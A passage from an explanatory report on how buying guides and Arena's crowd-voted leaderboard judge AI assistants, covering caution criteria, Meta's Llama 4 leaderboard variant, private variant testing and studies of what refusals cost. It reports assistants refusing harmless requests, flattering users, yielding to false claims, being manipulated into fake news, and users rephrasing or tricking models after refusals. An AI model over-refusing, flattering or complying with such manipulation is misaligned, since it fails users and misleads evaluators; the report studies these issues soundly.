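Other criteria do bear on safety. In 2024 CNET scored chatbots out of ten on factors that included accuracy, creativity, speed and the number of hallucinations, meaning false statements that an assistant presents as fact. Counting hallucinations penalises an assistant for making things up, by an amount that depends on the factor's weight, but scoring speed may penalise it for checking its answers if that takes time. Riverfront Times' *Best AI Chatbot Apps* included a research question whose answer testers could check against a specific source, and looked at data-handling policies where they seemed relevant. Modern Robotics & A.I. calls ChatGPT "the safest all-rounder" for most people, which in context means that few people will regret buying it. The reasons given are a generous free version, a wide range of uses and a cheap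 upgrade.

A guide is easier to check when its author explains the method. Robert Irvine, who tested ten free chatbots for a magazine, printed all ten of his prompts with his reason for each. The TechTarget writer listed topics that an answer about rock music might cover, from subgenres to record companies, and didn't rank the six assistants because users' questions vary so much.

Refusals get the most attention in reviews that set out to find them. In 2024 Gizmodo gave five chatbots 20 potentially controversial prompts on race, politics, sex, gender identity and violence, and presented the results as a test of "AI censorship". Gizmodo accepted that some subjects, such as child safety, obviously need moderation, but mainly complained that many chatbots withheld information that a simple Google search would turn up. That is a good argument that a particular refusal protects nobody, but it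 works less well as a general rule, because an assistant can also assemble scattered facts into instructions, while a page of search results doesn't. Someone auditing the article would therefore want to see each of the 20 prompts as well as the number each chatbot declined.

These examples show that a guide can reward answers for being usable, thorough or human-sounding without checking whether they are safe. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often this happens. One journalist wrote four of them, two date from 2024, and the outlets range from a national technology site to a software vendor's blog.

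### How Which? gave marks for caution

Which? made caution one of the five criteria in its 40-question test of September 2025. Under "ethical responsibility", its experts checked whether information and suggested actions came with clear warnings, such as prominent advice to consult a doctor. Laughlin was surprised at how rarely the tools told people with legal or financial questions to consult a registered professional.

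Perplexity came first with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) with 70%, Gemini with 69%, Copilot with 68%, ChatGPT with 64% and Meta AI with 55%. Perplexity had the highest marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, which were all of the criteria except ethical responsibility.

Expert marking caught errors that would have sounded plausible to most readers. ChatGPT told the testers that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries, but UK residents can generally visit without a visa, and visa-free travellers are not legally required to have insurance. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, but Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Meta AI was the worst tool overall, yet it corrected the false £25,000 Isa allowance that ChatGPT and Copilot had accepted,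 and suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

The ranking of Google's AI Overviews depended heavily on how Which? treated missing answers. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, and Which? scaled up the score as if the other 12 had gone equally well. Counting those 12 as zero would cut the score from 70% to 49% and move AI Overviews from second place to last. That would be harsh, since the searcher still gets ordinary links. But excluding them means that a product isn't penalized for failing to answer hard questions. The 28 questions may also have been easier than the rest, if Google shows summaries mainly where the web has a clear answer.

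The table gives the full marks from Which?'s July 2026 money test. The last column averages the four marks other than ethical responsibility.

| Tool | Accuracy | Honesty | Relevance and usefulness | Clarity and context | Ethical responsibility | Overall | Overall without ethical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 69% | 66% | 71% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
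| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 65% | 58% | 66% | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 69% | 56% | 68% | 47% | 60% | 63% |

Ethical responsibility counted for a fifth of the marks in Which?'s table but affected the order more than any other criterion. Scores for it varied by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for relevance and usefulness and 4 for honesty. Without it, Gemini and Copilot would have tied, and Perplexity would have finished just ahead of ChatGPT. Gemini therefore came first because of a criterion that most buying guides described here leave out. Gemini's answer on equity release, which scored 90 out of 100, won praise for clear warnings at the start.

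A company could easily exploit this criterion by putting a warning at the top of every answer, even when the user doesn't need one. This might or might not slightly lower its marks for clarity and usefulness. Under a stricter scheme, reviewers would check whether the warning fits the risk in the question and take marks off for a needless one.

Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last between the two tests is hard to interpret, because the second test covered only money, the companies had updated their products in the meantime, and the criteria had changed. OpenAI told Which? that its own tests with search switched on produced different results. Josh Wilson, who ran the July test, conceded to Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that it was "just a snapshot" and that someone asking the same questions at home would not get identical answers. But he argued that if even one user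 in 10 or 20 got the kind of bad answer his team recorded, a great many people could be harmed. That is a good reason to publish the bad answers, but a weaker reason to publish a ranking in which two percentage points separate first place from second.

### What a short test misses

Serious failures may be rare enough that reviewers miss them. Suppose an assistant encourages a harmful plan in one of every 100 conversations in which a user proposes one. A reviewer who tries seven such conversations has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99⁷) of seeing the fault at least once. The chance rises to 33% with 40 conversations, and reaching 95% takes about 300. Most reviewers run fewer than seven, because their prompts also have to cover coding, travel and fiction.

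Repeating a test matters for the same reason. An assistant can give different answers to the same question, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact suggests in the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A reviewer who records only one answer per prompt cannot tell whether the assistant would answer correctly again.

These tests also leave out long conversations. Caswell judged the answers to single prompts, and Wilson's team opened a freshly installed browser for each question so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. That makes a comparison fairer, but it excludes the way people use an assistant when they confide in it for weeks. An assistant that corrects a false belief in its first reply may agree with it by the thirtieth, and neither test would detect the change.

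Reviewers also don't react to an answer as a vulnerable user would. A journalist who invents a question about high blood pressure can calmly compare the reply with another, while someone afraid of taking tablets may read only the part that mentions waiting a few months. Finding out how such users respond means studying them, with proper safeguards, or at least asking clinicians who treat them to mark the answers.

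Finally, a reviewer may not know the right answer. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, from the Australian consumer association CHOICE, shows how much it helps when they do. ChatGPT recommended a Samsung robot vacuum cleaner for its strong suction. CHOICE had already tested that machine on pet hair in carpet and given it 25%, equal second-worst in its latest review. Without those results, the recommendation would have looked good. Similarly, the Which? journalist who asked ChatGPT for the best savings rate on 10 March 2026 had written about savings for years, and was surprised by some of the replies.

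### What publishers earn, and from whom

Many technology sites earn commission when a reader buys through their links. Ticong's *10 Best AI Chatbots for 2026* (2026), a guide on eWeek, has a notice that the site may make money from links to partners and that its recommendations are editorially independent. Consumer associations can earn commission too. Martin's *What is an AI chatbot and which one is best?*, a Which? guide that goes back to 2023, has a notice about affiliate commission. Which? says this commission supports its mission.

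A notice of this kind doesn't show that a company paid for the verdict. Commission could bias a ranking if some AI companies pay more than others, or if only some pay at all. On the page where ChatGPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5, the shopping panel offered laptops, so the site would have earned the same from a laptop sale whichever assistant won. Income from laptops and advertising depends on how many people visit the page, which may tempt a publisher to give an emphatic verdict when the honest result is a draw. Headlines such as "it wasn't even close", on Tom's Guide's five-prompt test, are consistent with this.

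Larger sums pass directly between publishers and AI companies. Future, which owns Tom's Guide and TechRadar, announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024 that brought its articles into ChatGPT. Vox Media, publisher of The Verge, signed a content deal with OpenAI earlier that year. The New York Times Company, which owns the product-review site Wirecutter, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Ziff Davis, which then owned CNET, PCMag and ZDNET, sued OpenAI in April 2025. Publishers have a reason to be kind to an AI company that licenses their work and harsh to one they are suing, so readers should know about any such deal or lawsuit.

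There seems to be no study of whether these ties change verdicts. The three Tom's Guide contests don't fit simple favouritism, because they all came after Future's deal with OpenAI and Claude won two of them 7–0. But three articles by one journalist can't rule out subtler effects, such as on which assistants get reviewed. A proper test would compare reviews of the same models by publishers with and without deals, before and after the deals began.

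Reviewers may also compete with the products they judge. Grannell (2026), in *7 reasons to think twice about using ChatGPT, or any AI chatbot*, suggests that shoppers might prefer more traditional sources of advice. He was writing for Stuff, a gadget magazine that publishes product reviews. Which? advertised its £49-a-year money membership on the page that reported the chatbots' mistakes, and Wilson joked that perfect scores would be "bad news for me". Such competition gives reviewers a reason to mark harshly. This probably lowers scores overall more than it changes their order, since Which? has little reason to prefer Copilot to Perplexity.

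### Reviewers who go looking for faults

Reporters also test whether assistants flatter users, make things up or comply with harmful requests, so the case against product journalism is weaker than the buying guides alone suggest. In *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, written for TechRadar, Collins (2026) argued with assistants about climate change. He made false claims, posed as an expert and threatened to delete his account to see what would make them change their answers. Some pushed back better than others. This kind of test rewards an assistant for resisting its user, and it is closer to a real conversation than a single prompt because the tester argues back.

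Reporters fault assistants for refusing too little as well as too much. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) reported an investigation that found ChatGPT the easiest to manipulate into producing convincing fake news. A company that read only this article would conclude that more refusals bring better coverage, the opposite of what it would conclude from Gizmodo's. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. Assistants can also earn good publicity for accuracy, as when NPR reported that they handled foreign propaganda surprisingly well.

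Reviewers regularly cover privacy. In Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, Caswell compared what happens to users' conversations and found that the rules on using them to improve future models vary dramatically between services. Privacy settings suit this kind of journalism because a reviewer can look them up in an afternoon. Economists call features that buyers can check before choosing a product "search qualities", and the harm from a flattering answer isn't one of them.

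All of this evidence consists of examples. No systematic content analysis seems to have measured how reviews of AI assistants treat safety, so nobody knows what share of them reward caution, punish it or never test it. Such a study would be cheap. Researchers could take every comparison that a fixed list of outlets published in a year and have two people independently record, for each round, whether the prompt gave any reason for caution, whether an assistant refused or hedged, whether that was justified, and whether that assistant won. They would need to count buying guides and investigations separately, since a shopper looking for "the best AI chatbot" may read only the guides.

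## Reading a leaderboard built from users' votes

Arena's leaderboard pools the preferences of a very large number of visitors, whereas a buying guide usually reflects one journalist's taste. Arena publishes its method, so readers can work out what a lead in the ranking means and how easily a company could gain one by luck or by pleasing voters.

### From votes to scores

Each vote settles a "battle" between two anonymous answers, which can also end in a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate chess and video-game players, which gives each AI model a rating R. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

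P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A should therefore win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties. With a 10-point lead, A should win about 51%, and with a 200-point lead, about 76%.

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64% of its battles with B, and B wins 64% of its battles with C. A is then rated 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of battles with C, even if no one has compared the two. The prediction can fail if the people who compared A with B wanted different things from those who compared B with C.

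Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction about which model voters will prefer. A high score therefore means that voters preferred a model to its rivals, which may all give bad medical advice.

Models near the top have similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

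Arena publishes a confidence interval for each model's score and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks the model could hold, given all the models' intervals. In sample results published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, a preview of Grok 3 scored 1071, with an interval from 1064 to 1079. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1067, with an interval from 1059 to 1075. Because the intervals overlap so much, these figures don't establish that voters prefer Grok.

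Arena also filters votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name, and it removes surplus copies of very common prompts, which takes out about 10% of votes. In September 2025 it began to exclude voters with statistically anomalous patterns. These filters make it harder to cheat or vote at random, but they don't remove the votes of people who sincerely prefer a wrong answer.

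### What a vote leaves out

Some voters can check what they read. A programmer can run the code, and an accountant may spot a wrong tax limit. But Arena doesn't ask voters to verify anything, and checking takes far longer than voting. *Style Over Substance* (2025), an experiment on how people and AI judges rate answers, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately improved the AI judges' ratings, but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers. Asking untrained voters to pay attention to accuracy may therefore not be enough.

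In November 2025 Arena added rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare. These rankings sort prompts by subject, so a patient's vote on a medical answer counts as much as a pharmacist's. In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Arena, which records signals from later in a session, such as file downloads and retries, when models carry out longer tasks. These signals may show that a program didn't work, but they wouldn't capture an injury that happened a month later.

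### Correcting for length, formatting and tone

Voters like long, well-formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*) added an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation to separate this preference from the quality of the content. For length, they divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but for much more between answers of 20 and 40.

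Suppose two models are equally good, but A always writes twice as much as B and wins 60% of their battles. An uncorrected ranking puts A about 70 points ahead. If doubling an answer's length is worth 70 points, based on votes across the whole leaderboard, the corrected ranking removes A's lead. The calculation can separate the effect of length from that of quality because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.

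When Li and colleagues applied the correction for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than formatting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for example when they explain their reasoning, so the correction can take away deserved credit. A warning about withdrawal symptoms makes an answer longer, and if voters preferred the answer because of that warning, the correction may remove some of its advantage, just as it does for padding.

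In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Google model to classify answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the assistant to insult them. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. These are correlations, and cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

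None of these corrections measures whether an answer is true, whether it wrongly agrees with the user, or whether its certainty fits the evidence. If users voted for a calm answer of average length that endorsed stopping an antidepressant tonight, the corrections would not discount those votes. They also don't distinguish a justified refusal from a needless one, although Li and colleagues mention that the calculation could include words common in refusals. Arena doesn't apply the style correction everywhere. In August 2025, it left its search leaderboard uncorrected by default because style had a different effect there.

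### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, advertised "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena in a launch post (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

The model Meta released to the public differed from the one on the leaderboard. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had optimised the ranked version for conversation, and that testers noticed the discrepancy. Users found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in leaderboard battles.

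LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to optimise for human preference, and that LMArena was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. The Decoder (2025) reported that the public version was in 32nd place by 12 April, though the differences between scores were often marginal. The public version ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, so it was a respectable model but lacked the experimental version's advantage with voters.

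A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

The episode is good evidence that a large company tuned a model to voters' taste, but much weaker evidence that the tuning harmed users, because people who downloaded Maverick got the plainer model. The votes also can't show whether the chattier version gave worse advice.

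Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists a model before its public release only if the company publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The 30 April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let companies choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. An instruction to be cheerful could change a model's style without changing the model. The current policy no longer mentions choosing a system prompt.

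### Private tests and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A larger dispute began at the end of April 2025 over tests that the public couldn't see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under code names and published only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 such variants, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

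Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed battles and data. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Each battle can give a company a real user's prompt, and they estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

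Researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This is what one would expect if the model was learning the tastes of Arena's users more than it was improving in general.

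Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after suspecting that Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. LMArena was defending its own product. Both sides had something to gain, but much of their argument is about arithmetic that outsiders can repeat.

### How much a lucky score is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the largest of 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above zero. The best score is therefore about

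2.0 × 10 = 20 points

too high on average, although none of the variants is better than the others. Twenty points raises the expected win rate only from 50% to about 53%. With roughly three points between places, however, it could move a model up about seven places.

The effect shrinks as the number of votes grows. Roughly 1,200 decided votes against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings bring the standard error down to 10 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the advantage gained from 27 variants falls to about 13 points.

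Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

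Votes cast after release reduce the effect of luck on a winner's score. If a winner has a 20-point bonus from luck in its first 1,200 votes, then collects 2,000 more, and Arena counts them all equally, the average bonus falls to 20 × 1,200/3,200 = 7.5 points. Leaving out the first 1,200 votes would remove the bonus immediately.

Fresh votes can correct for a variant's lucky score, but they don't remove the effect of choosing among variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, makes this distinction and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if "best" means best for users. But real differences between variants matter more for safety than luck does. If one of 27 variants is more flattering than the rest and voters like flattery, later votes will confirm its lead, and the company will have picked the most flattering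 variant.

### Arena's reply, and what remains in dispute

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations and contested most of the main findings.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private tests | An unstated policy favoured a few companies | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit variants if there was capacity | The policy was public, but it is unclear whether smaller laboratories knew they could test many variants |
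| Gain from many variants | A simulation showed gains of up to about 100 points | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero | The lucky part is small once votes accumulate, but real differences between variants remain |
| Identical copies | They received different scores and ranks | The confidence intervals overlapped | Both are right, because a ranking without ties turns noise into places |
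| Training on Arena data | It more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes | No public experiment settles how much it helps on the live leaderboard |
| Share of open models | Fully open-source models received under 9% of the data | Open models made up 40.9% | Mostly a difference of definition, since LMArena also counted models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training |
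| Frequency of battles | Large companies' models appeared far more often | Arena showed the best models more often to improve the experience | They agree that it happened and disagree about whether it was fair |
| Retired models | Arena removed many without notice | It promised to mark retired models clearly | Arena now keeps a public list |

LMArena has the stronger argument about the 100 points. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports incompatible results from it, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate of 11 points is plausible, since the calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

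LMArena's first public replies dealt less well with selective reporting. LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025) objects in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this doesn't address the problem, because a company can still choose its highest-scoring variant and keep the other scores private. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores, which Arena's current policy doesn't require. Such a note would also help people assessing safety, who could ask what the rejected variants were like.

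### Entering near-copies

A company can also benefit from luck publicly, by entering several nearly identical models on the leaderboard. Hays and colleagues at MIT call this strategic candidacy. Each copy collects its own votes, so it may score higher than the original by chance. Adding a copy also changes the mix of opponents every model faces, but the researchers prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. A company with a reasonable but uncertain chance of first place therefore gains from entering another copy.

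Suppose ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to about 36%.

To estimate the effect in practice, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true quality of each model, simulated new votes, and added up to five copies of one model at a time. Adding a single copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts. The simulation shows that companies would benefit from adding copies, but not how many do so.

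Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each company ranks its own models, and a model's score can't exceed that of any model the company placed above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 happens to score 1400 and copy 2 scores 1420, Arena would lower copy 2 to 1400. The company would benefit from the luckier copy only if it had guessed in advance which one that would be, so the second copy gives it almost no advantage.

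A company might still have reasons to misreport its order. If its closed model is slightly better but its open model could win the ranking for open models, it may put the open model first to protect it from an unlucky score for the closed one. Companies may also not know which of their models voters will prefer. Hays and colleagues therefore propose one version that uses the company's order only where the confidence intervals overlap, and another that applies the order separately within each leaderboard. Arena's changelog up to late October 2026 has no entry about adopting any version. The remedy also deals only with luck, so a company that has learned that voters prefer its more flattering model can truthfully rank that model first.

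### Arena's rules, money and customers today

Under its present policy, Arena lists a model only if the public can use it and it has received at least 1,000 votes. Once Arena has started testing a public model, the model's developer cannot stop the test or hide the score. At least one of the two models in every battle must be public. If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena introduced this label in September 2025.

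Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing every private result permanently and limiting each company to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. Under the present rules, companies can still test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw them. They receive the results privately, along with conversations to help them improve their models. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered them up to 20% of the votes, while the present version states no limit. Arena has moved closer to its critics on how it selects models for battles. It now says that public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, and it weights the votes to offset any remaining imbalance.

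Since July 2026, companies have also been able to get models ranked without new votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, which scores models with software trained on millions of preferences from Arena voters. If those voters favoured cheerful answers over accurate ones, AutoEvals is likely to reproduce that preference faster than new votes would.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. When its founders announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company, LMArena promised to stay "neutral, open, and accessible to everyone". In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). Its annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and had reached $100 million by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin,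 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

None of the criticisms described here shows that paying for Arena's evaluations improves a model's score, and Arena would lose much of its value to customers if people stopped trusting the ranking. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect Arena's rules than individual scores. For example, a company that pays to learn what voters like has little reason to want its rejected variants published, and Arena has a reason to keep that company happy.

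## Testing whether a comparison punishes refusals

A refusal gives an Arena voter nothing to use, so it will usually lose to an answer. The effect on safety depends on how often refusals lose and whether voters treat needless refusals differently from justified ones. Penalizing needless refusals encourages companies to build more useful assistants, but penalizing justified ones rewards companies whose assistants answer dangerous requests.

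### How refusals fare with voters

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena battles in which a user sent one request and compared two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorted the rest. Ethical refusals cite safety, law or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. Answers that raise a concern but still attempt the task count as disclaimers. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

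| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons against ordinary answers, while ethical disclaimers won 27%. The overall win rate for disclaimers was higher, at 38%, because some of the responses they were compared with were refusals.

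Voters penalized refusals less when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the requests that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as hate, violence and help with crime. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7% and lost 55%. For requests flagged as illicit, refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%, probably because the other model had often refused too.

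About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to requests the filter had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. If a tie counts as half a win, these refusals account for roughly three-quarters of the total penalty. Most of the penalty was therefore probably for over-refusal, although the filter is a crude guide to danger and might well miss a question about stopping an antidepressant tonight.

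The models in this data set date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since changed how their assistants refuse. Arena's users also choose to take part, and they may be more eager than most people to see what a model will do.

### From lost votes to lost places

Suppose that 5% of a model's battles end in an ethical refusal and the rest in ordinary answers. With Pasch's figures, its win rate is

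0.95 × 36% + 0.05 × 8% = 34.6%,

which is 1.4 points lower than if it never refused. Between evenly matched models, Arena's rating formula turns one percentage point into about seven rating points, so the refusals cost about 10 rating points. Near the top of the leaderboard, where roughly three points separate neighbours, that is about three places.

This calculation gives no credit for ties, and refusals tie more often than ordinary answers. The loss falls to about 8 rating points if each tie counts as half a win, and rises to about 12 if ties are left out.

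Most models probably refuse less than 5% of requests. In Pasch's data, 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. WildChat's curators had removed toxic requests, so the rates on unfiltered traffic may be higher. At a refusal rate of 2.7%, the loss falls to between 4 and 6 rating points. Ratings are also relative, so a model loses points only if it refuses more often than its rivals.

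Refusing only illicit requests lowers a model's rating much less. When ties count as half-wins, those refusals scored about 40%, compared with 51% for ordinary answers. A model that refused only illicit requests, in 1% of its battles, would lose less than one rating point. A company would therefore gain little on Arena by answering such requests, at least while its rivals also refuse them. If rivals began answering them, many of those ties would become losses, and refusing would lower the model's rating more.

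### The same request, refused and answered

Votes can't show how a model would have fared if it had answered the request it refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, criticises Pasch for making no causal adjustment. That is a little harsh, since both answers in a battle respond to the same request, and Pasch's regression controls for the competing models and the length of their answers. With those controls, the regression still puts the loss from refusing at 37 percentage points, but it can't rule out that a model inclined to refuse would also have written a poor answer.

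Kireyev, of the London School of Economics, uses the fact that models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and grant an identical one in another. Two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an open-weight model, began with the same request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". In one, the model refused and the user left, while in the other it wrote the speech and the user carried on.

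Exact duplicates are too scarce to settle the matter, so Kireyev also uses similar requests. From a request's content and a risk score, software predicts two things: *m*, the chance that the user would send another message after getting an answer, and *e*, the chance that the model would refuse. *Y* is 1 if the user did send another message and 0 if not. With *N* refused conversations, the effect of a refusal is

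(1/*N*) × [Σ over refused (*Y* − *m*) − Σ over answered (*e*/(1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*)].

The sum over refused conversations compares what users did with a prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The sum over answered conversations corrects errors in that prediction, giving the most weight to requests that the model was likely to refuse.

In the log of one GPT-4 version, ten conversations began with the same request for an episode of a children's cartoon in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. One of the refused users had a 29% predicted chance of continuing and left, which subtracts 0.29 from the total. The user who got the episode had a 37% predicted chance of continuing and also left, which adds about 0.37. This keeps the method from counting departures that would have happened anyway as effects of refusals.

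This correction can be large. Users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but after adjustment the gap was 3 points and could have been due to chance. Refusals are more common on risky requests, and people who send those tend to leave early regardless of the reply.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public logs from 2023 to 2025. Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, and 13 of the 19 combinations of model and pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The loss shrank across three successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. For GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model, it was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

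Refusals can have a clear effect on individual conversations but a small effect across all of them. In the sample of ordinary traffic for GPT-4o, the model refused 540 risky requests in 14,848 conversations, and each refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points. Refusals therefore cut short about 41 conversations, or 0.3% of the total.

Users who keep writing after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. After a refusal, 58% of the messages that users typed repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick the model into complying. A user who leaves may have wanted something dangerous, in which case the refusal worked. Kireyev measured only whether the conversation continued, so the results don't show whether refusals make people cancel a subscription. The logs come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts. Unmeasured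 differences between requests could also still bias the estimates.

The method costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. Any company that keeps its logs could therefore measure what it loses by refusing requests, and wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer or a leaderboard. Kireyev warns that a company could misuse the result to keep users engaged by refusing fewer harmful requests, and asks anyone who uses the method to report the benefits of refusing too.

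### How the wording changes the cost

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether a better-worded refusal annoys people less. They asked 480 Americans to rate 3,840 responses to questions that could be innocent or malicious. One participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and another as someone looking for material to offend people with. The responses came in five styles:

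- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
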